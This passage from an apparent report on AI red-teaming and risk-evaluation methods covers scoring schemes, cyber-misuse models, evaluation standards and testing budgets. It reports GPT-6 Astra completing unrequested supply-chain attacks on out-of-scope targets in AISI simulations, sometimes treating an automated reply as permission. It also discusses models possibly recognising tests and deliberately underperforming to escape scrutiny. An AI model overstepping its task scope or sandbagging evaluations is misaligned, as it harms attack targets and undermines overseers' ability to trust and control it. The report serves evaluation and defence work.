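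*Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with seven domains, including privacy, misuse of tools and "governance", which covers pursuing a measurable target at the expense of the real aim. The researchers, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, tested two AI agents, a restaurant receptionist and a stock adviser, each with four models. A generator produced 120 scenarios per domain, and GPT-4o judged each conversation against five to seven yes-or-no criteria. A scenario's score is the share of criteria that the agent violated. The domain score is the average of the scenario scores, with 10% extra weight for findings that people confirmed. A heatmap shows the domain score as green (up to 20), yellow (20 to 60) or red (above 60).

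Despite the formula, severity plays almost no part in the overall score, which is a plain average of the seven domains. The results for the stock adviser show how much this choice matters:

| Model | Published overall score | Governance counts double | Access control left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50.0 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small | 36.4 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
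| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7 | 40.0 | 41.7 |

Gemini has the lowest published risk, but Mistral has the lowest risk in the other two columns. The access control scores are especially doubtful, since Kimi scored zero there only because of runtime errors. Counting those errors as an absence of risk lowered Kimi's overall score by almost seven points.

The heatmap's colours can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues describe governance and privacy as dark red in most configurations, but only four of those 16 cells are red by their own bands. All 56 domain scores are multiples of five, which would be very unlikely for averages over 120 scenarios. They may have rounded the scores or used fewer scenarios than they describe.

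The scores measure how often a model judge found violations in deliberately difficult scenarios. The researchers replaced any scenario that drew no concerning response from a baseline agent with strong safety instructions. This makes sense for finding weaknesses, but a privacy score of 65 therefore doesn't mean a 65% chance of a leak. People checked 200 responses per system and agreed strongly with the judge about high scores but less about borderline ones. Some of the criteria are also doubtful. In one published example, a user asked for details of the last stock purchase, the agent described a purchase the user had made, and the judge counted it as a full privacy violation.

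Kumar and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture matters more than its model. The stock adviser, which consists of several cooperating agents, averaged 40.5, while the receptionist averaged 29.5. But the two systems also differ in their jobs, tools and software frameworks, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference caused the gap in scores. The heatmap is most useful for deciding what to examine first. A developer who sees 80 for privacy should read those transcripts, whatever the right weight for privacy is.

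### Grades relative to a reference system

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark covering 12 hazards, instead grades a system by comparing its failure rate with those of reference systems, measured on the same prompts with the same judge. This avoids having to set an absolute acceptable failure rate, but it assumes that the reference systems are a sensible standard.

Suppose a scheme of this kind calls a system "good" if its failure rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate. If the judge flags 6% of the reference's responses, B's 9% just qualifies, while A's 15% doesn't. If the organisers later choose a better reference with a rate of 3%, B's rate is three times as high and B loses its grade, although B hasn't changed. Reports should therefore give the date of a grade and the version of the reference.

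Using the same judge for both systems does not cancel out its errors in the ratio of their failure rates. A poor judge's false positives add nearly the same amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards one and makes safe and unsafe systems look more alike. With the company's judge, the reference's measured rate of 6% corresponds to a true rate of about 1.2%, and B's 9% to 4.7%. B therefore fails about four times as often as the reference, although its measured rate is only one and a half times as high.

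Relative grades help a buyer choose between products, but the buyer can learn little from them about whether any product is safe enough, because the reference itself may not be safe enough.

### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

The fraud model is a small example of an explicit probabilistic model, which sets out each step between a test score and a harm. The risk-management organisation SaferAI has built much larger ones for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the annual economic damage as

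$$\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, such as getting into the network and then moving through it. The probability of success is therefore the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the previous step:

$$P(\text{success})=\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{i-1},B)$$

Here $B$ is a benchmark score, expressed as the hardest task the attackers' AI can solve. The researchers first used incident data and expert review to describe a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking problems.

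Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave a best guess and a range for each input, discussed their reasons and then gave new estimates. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make those estimates in five expert "personas". One human expert checked them for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates.

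In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 increased the expected damage, but the size of the increase depended on who gave the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Some answers were also hard to defend. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and the simulated experts sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less.

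In two scenarios, the expected damage fell when attackers gained access to AI, partly because the simulated experts thought current tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed the rare large losses that had raised the baseline's average. This would have lowered the expected damage even if AI made no difference to a typical attack.

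Only the benchmark scores and some of the baseline data are measured. Experts judge how a score relates to a real attack. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, and they leave out any improvement in defences. A factor for safeguards, like $g$ in the fraud model, would lower every estimate that involves AI. Unlike in the fraud model, no single input explains most of the uncertainty, so better data on any one input wouldn't reduce it much.

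The inputs also become outdated quickly. Murray and colleagues based their current AI level partly on a model that solved 55% of Cybench. By December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was advising organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The structure of SaferAI's models could still be valid after such a change, but somebody would have to re-estimate the values.

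### What a rate of 29.2% supports

In September 2026, the UK's AISI published a test result that readers could easily mistake for a risk estimate. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave it security tasks in a simulated environment, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the task's scope in 29.2% of runs. Such attacks deliver malicious code through software that victims trust. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

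The result clearly supports the claim that Astra, without those classifiers, can carry out such an attack when nobody has asked for one. One ambiguous instruction doesn't fully explain this behaviour, because Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the task to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

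The claim that Astra does this more often than Sol *in these simulations* is also reasonable, but how strongly the results support it depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, for example, the rates would correspond to 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol, and a 95% interval for the gap would be roughly 8 to 37 percentage points.

The 29.2% attack rate applies only to the situations AISI tested, not to all of Astra's tasks or even all its cybersecurity tasks. AISI used information from earlier incidents to decide what to test, so these situations were far more likely than ordinary work to provoke an attack. Suppose, using two invented figures, that one task in 10,000 puts the model in a similar situation and that safeguards stop 99% of the attacks. Astra would then complete about three attacks per ten million tasks. This result is directly proportional to how often such situations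 arise and to the share of attacks that safeguards miss.

Astra was flagged less often than Sol for more serious misbehaviour when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. The earlier result therefore does not show that Astra is worse behaved overall. Both findings can hold, because Astra may cause fewer problems in ordinary work and more in rare situations that encourage attacks. Those situations could still account for most of the risk if the harm from each is large enough.

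Both results are also uncertain because the model may have recognised the test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, said of its own tests of Astra that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about alignment, as Transformer reports. A high rate is harder to dismiss, since a model faking safe behaviour would be unlikely to attack anyone. But a model that recognises its targets as simulated may attack them more readily than it would real ones. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results, and says only that the model could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside it.

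### Thresholds and "cannot rule out"

A threshold turns a continuous result into a decision. Developers usually set one for a dangerous capability and commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Deciding what to do is difficult when the evidence is unclear.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company also paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI meant the evidence wasn't good enough to exclude the dangerous case. It gave no probability, and its statement is compatible with a chance of 5% or 60%. After further investigation, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It said safeguards had to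 stop malicious users from carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets, and had to cover unauthorised actions by the model itself.

Suppose the company will release B only if the true success rate is below 10%. B passes if the company looks only at the estimate of 4.7%, but the interval extends to 11.5%, so the company can't rule out a rate above the threshold. If it requires the whole interval to be below 10%, B fails. The company could then measure the judge's false positive rate on 1,000 labelled failures instead of 100. If everything else stayed the same, the upper limit would fall to about 9.6% and B would pass.

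This rule penalizes the developer for weak evidence, which is a good incentive to collect stronger evidence. But it works only if the interval accounts for the important sources of error. If a test elicits a capability poorly, it can produce a low score with a narrow interval, and the developer may then wrongly conclude that the model lacks that capability.

A safety margin allows for such errors by setting the threshold below the level that would be unacceptable. If a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous when it solves half of a set of hacking tasks, the developer might require stronger safeguards once the model solves 20% of them. The margin has to cover what the test missed and any progress before the next test.

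A recent test shows how little warning a margin may give. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the number of runs at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A threshold of 20% on this test would have given no warning, because no model scored between 0% and 100%. Developers can get earlier warnings by recording how far a model gets before it fails, or by including easier networks.

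Even 11 successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 76%, if the runs are independent. The larger uncertainty is what success on this network implies. AISI says the results show the models' minimum abilities, and that the models could do better with more money or a human guide. But a misconfigured router gave the models more access than intended, and no security team was trying to stop them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still urges organisations to strengthen their defences now.

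### Numerical estimates and false precision

The main objection to risk models is that they turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. If someone multiplies five guesses and reports $9,400, a reader may assume the figure is precise. The tenfold disagreement between human and simulated experts in SaferAI's study suggests that even the first digit of such an estimate may mean little. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions.

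They still see good reasons to publish numerical risk estimates. Without an estimate of risk, a developer can't say how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. Numbers also let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call fraud a "medium" risk may have very different losses in mind without realizing it. Murray and colleagues point out that the nuclear and aviation industries also moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment, over decades. But those industries had failures to learn from, whereas information about attacks is harder to get because attackers publish little about their methods and victims often keep quiet.

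The objection is convincing against a single figure, but much less so against a range with stated assumptions. A verbal rating relies on the same guesses without showing them. A range can still mislead if it leaves out possible harms or if the experts were all wrong in the same way. An average can also hide the risk of severe harm, and Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. In the fraud model, the chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year is about 8%.

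How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a new filter would prevent all of B's extra fraud. If it costs $100 a year, it is worth buying even at the bottom of the range, and if it costs $1 million, fraud alone doesn't justify it even at the top. At $20,000, the filter costs less than the average loss of $37,000 but more than the median of $9,000. Whether to buy it then depends mostly on the invented 1% figure for how often B's help leads to an extra fraud, so the company should try to replace that guess with a measurement before buying.

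## Standards of validity and practicability, and what they leave out

Readers can't tell from a figure like B's 4.7% whether anyone has checked the judge used to produce it. Buyers, insurers and regulators usually can't repeat the test, so they need assurance that the testers did it properly. Standards are the usual way to provide this, and several bodies have written relevant documents since 2025. But nearly all are voluntary, and the international guidance for outside evaluators excludes red teaming.

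### Who has to follow which document

| Document | Intended users | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers of the most advanced models | Final, July 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Technical staff who evaluate AI systems | Public draft, January 2026 |
| International network's guidance | Third-party evaluators | Published July 2026 |
| OWASP manual | People who test generative AI systems | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
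| ISO/IEC 42119 series | People who test AI systems of any kind | Part 2 published November 2025, red-teaming part unfinished |

Only the EU Code is tied to binding law. The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on developers of general-purpose models, and further obligations on those whose models pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers can voluntarily sign the Code and then follow it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the AI Office's text, however, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that don't sign have to prove compliance in other ways. In April 2026, the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta wasn't on the list.

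NIST doesn't seem to have issued a final version of AI 800-2, and the July guidance from NAAIMES, the international network, still refers readers to the draft. In August, NIST published a second draft, described in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of any kind of AI system, including its effects in real use. Comments on that draft closed on 6 October.

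OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, gives practical guidance on red teaming in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026). The manual divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface (the places where an attacker could get in), exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. This broad approach suits products whose weakness may lie outside the model, as in the video application that Microsoft's team tested.

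ISO and IEC are working more slowly. Part 2 of their 42119 series, which is already published (ISO, 2025), applies existing software-testing standards to AI and has testers choose their methods according to the system's risks. ISO (2026) still lists Part 3, on verification and validation, as a draft. ISO registered the project for Part 7, on red teaming, in April 2025, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, still listed it as an early work item in May 2026. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* describes a further proposed part, on assessing systems that answer text prompts, which is meant to build on Part 7.

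### The three requirements in the EU Code

Appendix 3 of the AI Office's Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour" and divides it into three parts. Internal validity means the results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological faults that could undermine them. External validity means people can use the results "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Reproducibility is the ability to "obtain consistent model evaluation results using the same input data", techniques, code and conditions.

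The Code gives examples of how a developer might demonstrate each. For internal validity, it could use large enough samples, calculate statistical power, hide irrelevant information from the people who label responses, and rerun the test with different prompts or safeguards. For external validity, it could document how the test environment differs from real use. For reproducibility, it could have an independent team repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office enough of the data and code. Because these are only examples, two developers can satisfy the same requirement with very different evidence.

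Reproducibility in this sense requires only running the same pipeline again. Having someone write new goals and new code for the same question would be a harder test of whether a finding depends on one team's choices. The Code's glossary also has no entry for construct validity. If the company's 200 goals included the 15 harmless questions that A answered, the test could still have blinded labellers and return the same rates every time. The definition of internal validity is broad enough to count the harmless questions as a methodological fault, but a tester who worked through the examples might never think to reread the goals. NAAIMES handles this better because it tells evaluators to define what they are measuring and justify why the test measures it.

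The Code's most relevant requirement for red teaming is that developers test how well their safeguards work under attack, including jailbreaking and attempts to remove the safeguards by further training. They must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they have to test it. For example, if a model can help with cyberattacks and its developer decides to release it because a filter blocks such requests, the filter needs much more testing than it would if the model had no such ability.

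### What the documents cover at each stage

| Stage | EU Code | NIST draft | International guidance | OWASP manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and threat model | Write scenarios for each systemic risk | Define the objective and document what each benchmark measures | The same, but only for existing tests | Planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface |
| Attempts | Elicit the model's abilities and attack its safeguards | Optimise prompts and tools where the objective requires it | Tune prompts on separate items; excludes red teaming | Exploitation, persistence |
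| Running the target | Vary the conditions and disclose the environment | Decide on internet access, agent budgets and stopping rules | Start with small runs and keep full logs; excludes agents | No separate phase |
| Judge | Blind the labellers or report their agreement | Choose and document how to score | Compare the judge with human labels | No separate phase |
| Counting | Consider sample size, significance and power | Report confidence intervals or standard errors | The same, with power analysis where possible | No separate phase |
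| Risk statement | Model and estimate the risk, then decide whether it is acceptable | Qualify the claims | Excludes interpretation | Impact assessment |

The international guidance from NAAIMES does not cover red teaming, agents, propensity tests, the interpretation of results, assessments that need specialists, studies of how much AI helps people, or how to build a new test. The network started with automated capability tests because it expects them to be among the first that new evaluators run. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including the papers by Zhu and by Rabanser.

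The company's test still falls outside the guidance because the testers wrote their own goals, are testing refusals, and want to know what the results mean for customers. Much of the advice still applies, such as comparing the judge with people and keeping the logs, but it doesn't help with attackers. A capability test has no opponent who can try again after a failure, so there was little reason for the guidance to cover how many attempts an attacker should get or how to compare a fixed list of attacks with an adaptive search.

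Neither Appendix 3 of the Code nor the international guidance sets a maximum error rate for a judge. A universal limit might not help much, since the company's judge wrongly flags only 5% of failed attempts, yet more than half of its flags on B are probably false. A more useful rule would limit the error in the final success rate, which testers could reduce with a better judge or more human labels.

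### What Princeton researchers and civil-rights groups told NIST

NIST's draft names four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. In a comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers propose adding reliability as a fifth, which they divide into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent can predict when it is likely to fail) and safety. As evidence, they cite over 500 benchmark runs in which accuracy improved across newer models but overall reliability improved only slightly.

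They also object to treating repeated runs mainly as a way to trade cost against uncertainty. They argue that repetition should be a basic requirement because testing consistency takes several runs of each task. They used five. This is convincing for agents that act without supervision, but five runs cost five times as much as one, and a team that only wants an average success rate would often do better to spend the money on new tasks. They also ask evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures alongside the average, which adds almost nothing to the cost. If two agents each fail 5% of the time, one by misformatting a table and the other by deleting a database, their average success rates are the same despite the difference in harm.

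*Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), written by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and signed by 18 civil-rights and civil-society groups, focuses on what evaluators choose to measure. NFHA had tested whether several language models steered homebuyers to different homes because of race. It found that the most consequential decisions came at the start, when the team defined the harm, and that a well-run test could still miss discrimination if detecting it was not an objective.

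The usual red-teaming pipeline can miss discrimination, because it may not show in a single response. Suppose testers send a housing assistant 200 pairs of requests that differ only in the buyer's race. It recommends poorer neighbourhoods to 30% of the Black buyers and 10% of the white buyers. Each recommendation might look reasonable on its own, so a judge that reads one response at a time could flag none of them, giving an attack success rate of zero. The testers would need a success criterion that compares responses to matched requests. They would also need many pairs, or several responses to each request, since two identical requests can get different recommendations by chance.

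The letter asks NIST to make this kind of test explicit. It recommends checking for disparate treatment, where otherwise identical people get different responses because of a protected characteristic, and for disparate impact, where a system produces worse outcomes for one group. It also calls for stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare, with human review, red teaming and field tests alongside automated benchmarks. NFHA's own experience supports the last point, since staff who read some of the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

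NFHA also warns that a provider may withdraw the judge model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark for toxic language that relies on a scoring service called Perspective API, which is about to shut down. Anyone who wants to continue a series of results will have to change judges. The safest way is to run the old and new judges on the same saved responses while both are available. If the old judge flags 18 of B's responses and the new one flags 25, the seven extra flags come from the change of judge, not from B becoming less safe.

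*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a smaller group called the Box Commons, praises the draft's treatment of agents but finds no guidance on how often to repeat a test or what should trigger a new one. Retesting matters more when other organisations rely on the result, and the group says some insurers already use evaluation data to price liability cover. A fixed schedule alone wouldn't suit systems that can change at any time. A company that uses a provider's model could commit to retesting whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or a safeguard, and once a year in case the provider has changed something without telling it.

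### How much access and time evaluators get

An outside evaluator can follow all this advice and still get a poor result if the developer provides little access or time. The AI Office's Code is unusually specific about both. Under the Code, evaluation teams should get, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning, its raw output probabilities and its internal activations. They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results.

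Each kind of access makes a different measurement possible. With only a customer's account, evaluators can estimate how often the product gives harmful responses, but they can't tell whether an attack failed because the model refused or because it lacked the ability. A version without safeguards helps distinguish the two. The model's written reasoning and activations can help show whether it noticed the test. This access also creates security risks, since somebody could steal or misuse an unprotected model. The Code therefore tells developers to take precautions when they grant it.

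Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. In that time, evaluators have to design or adapt the test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. Two people working eight hours a day would have 320 hours, which is plenty for a few hundred chatbot responses but very little for an agent test built from scratch, since AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network. Evaluators who already have a tested environment can do far more in four weeks, but they depend on older tasks that a new model may find easy.

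Signatories must also appoint qualified external evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if a developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second applies to a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already qualified as a safe reference. The model must score no higher than the reference on quick capability benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk.

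The second exception saves effort where little has changed, but it relies heavily on those quick tests. A model that deliberately underperformed on them could qualify for less scrutiny. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement errors, which helps with ordinary noise but may not help with deception. A developer could reduce this risk by inviting outsiders to examine a few randomly chosen exempt models.

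Governments can get more access than private evaluators. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI, the US centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and its agreements with them allow tests in classified settings. The public can't check much of this work, so its value depends on how much people trust the agency.

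Access also depends on independence. The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control when drawing conclusions. A clause like the one that gave OpenAI approval over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does not fit this definition well.

### Spending a limited budget

NAAIMES expects many outside evaluators to have limited resources, but it does not specify which of its practices they should put first or whether a version of a test that needs fewer resources counts as good practice. That depends largely on which parts of testing need the most resources.

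The main expense of testing a chatbot is usually people's time. Suppose, with invented prices, that a response and a judge's verdict each cost one cent and a specialist costs $100 an hour. Testing both assistants once on 200 goals costs $8 for the models. Having the specialist read all 400 responses, at two minutes each, costs about $1,330. With 50 attempts per goal, the models cost $400 and the reading would cost about $67,000, so the company would need an automated judge and could afford to have people check only a sample.

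Agents can reverse this. If each run costs $5, testing both assistants once on 200 tasks costs $2,000, and the five runs per task that the Princeton researchers used would cost $10,000. As a compromise, the company could run every task once and repeat a random 40 four more times, for $3,600, to get a rough idea of how consistent each assistant is. The repeated tasks have to be random because repeating only failed tasks would make the assistants look less consistent than they are.

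Before any full run, testers should try a few items and read all the output. NAAIMES recommends alternating between small debugging runs and larger ones until the set-up works. Ten goals on each of the two assistants produce 20 responses, which one person can read in 40 minutes. That is enough to notice a missing system prompt or a judge that flags every refusal.

The usual advice after that is to test more goals rather than repeat each one more often. In the earlier case, where an assistant's 9% success rate varies widely between goals, suppose testers can make 1,000 attempts. Five attempts at each of 200 goals give a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, while one attempt at each of 1,000 goals gives about 1.8 points. But somebody has to write the other 800 goals, which would take about 133 hours at ten minutes each, including a check against the success criterion. A company that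 already has a large pool of suitable goals should use more of them, but one that has to pay specialists to write each goal may do better with some repeats.

Human labels are most useful where the judge is most likely to be wrong. Suppose B has produced 1,000 responses, the judge has flagged 90, and a specialist has six or seven hours, enough to read 200. If the specialist reads a random 200, about nine will be real successes, and the true rate among the 1,000 could be from about 2.5% to 8%. The specialist could instead read all 90 flagged responses and a random 110 of the others. With the judge's usual error rates, about 42 of the flagged responses will be real successes. If none of the 110 is a success, the true rate is between 4.2% and about 6.5%, a much narrower range.

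If a test covers many kinds of harm, a cheap automated run can help decide where specialists should look. NAAIMES suggests using automated tests as a baseline or for screening, alongside regular human review. But nobody may then examine the categories that the screening wrongly cleared. Suppose the company screens 12 hazards and can afford to have experts investigate four. It could choose the three with the highest success rates and pick the fourth at random from the rest. If the experts find serious failures in the random one, the company can't trust its screening to rule hazards out.

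BenchRisk, a scheme published in 2025, offers a more systematic way to set priorities. It scores benchmarks by the ways in which they could fail and the mitigations in place against those failures. The company could make a similar list for its own comparison of A and B:

| Possible failure | What it could do to the result | Mitigation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong system prompt or chat template | Change a success rate by tens of points | Inspect the exact text sent in a pilot run | Under an hour |
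| Judge misreads one assistant more often | Shrink the corrected gap from 7.1 points to 1.6 | Read all 48 flagged responses and 100 others | 5 hours |
| Harmless questions among the goals | Account for the whole 12-flag gap | Have two specialists reread all 200 goals | 13 hours |
| Random variation in responses | Move each count by several flags | Collect four more responses per goal | $32 for the models |

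Two people could do all of this in less than two days, so a lack of money is a poor excuse for publishing an unchecked success rate from a chatbot test of this size.

Preregistration is another precaution that takes little effort, and the network's glossary describes it as best practice. The testers write down their planned experiments and draft the report of results before they start testing the model. If the company has already committed to comparing overall success rates, for example, nobody can switch to comparing fraud alone because B looks better there.

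### Publishing tests and keeping them secret

Readers can check a test most thoroughly when they can see all of it. Chouldechova and colleagues could not have shown that many of the 160 "harmful" prompts were harmless if Chu's team had not published them. But published goals can end up in training data, and publishing a successful red-teaming attempt may give others a working attack.

The DualChem benchmark shows the benefits and drawbacks of keeping test questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions with both beneficial and dangerous uses. The company Scale AI developed it with the US government's centre for AI testing at NIST, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI. Scale keeps the questions from AI developers because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. It tested about 30 models and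 found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

This could be a serious weakness in the models' safeguards, or it could be reasonable behaviour if most of the questions are ones a chemistry student might ask. Specialists with doctorates reviewed the questions, which is some reassurance, but outsiders who can't read them can't tell which explanation is right.

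A trusted third party can hold the test data for everyone. NIST launched a programme to do this, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, some participants contribute datasets and tasks, and others submit models. NIST runs the tests and reports how the models compare, without letting developers train on the data. The first tasks are for models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS reports that participation is voluntary, that the programme will expand in four phases, and that NIST has warned against reading too much into early results from so few tasks.

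Blind data of this kind prevents developers from fitting their models to the test, but somebody still has to read the items to check that the test is a good one. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every question. The AI Office's Code addresses this by forbidding signatories to store or analyse external evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission if doing so would undermine the evaluation. Evaluators may struggle to verify compliance, so it is safer to keep some goals in reserve and use each only once.

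The company could publish its success criterion, the rules for choosing goals, the judge's error rates and the results for each category, along with a few retired goals that wouldn't help anyone commit a crime. It could then give an outside laboratory confidential access to all 200 goals and the full logs. The laboratory could check the goals, rescore the responses, and write 200 new goals under the same threat model. If B fails on about 9% of the original goals but 20% of the new ones, readers will learn, without seeing any working attacks, that the first result depended on the company's choice of goals.
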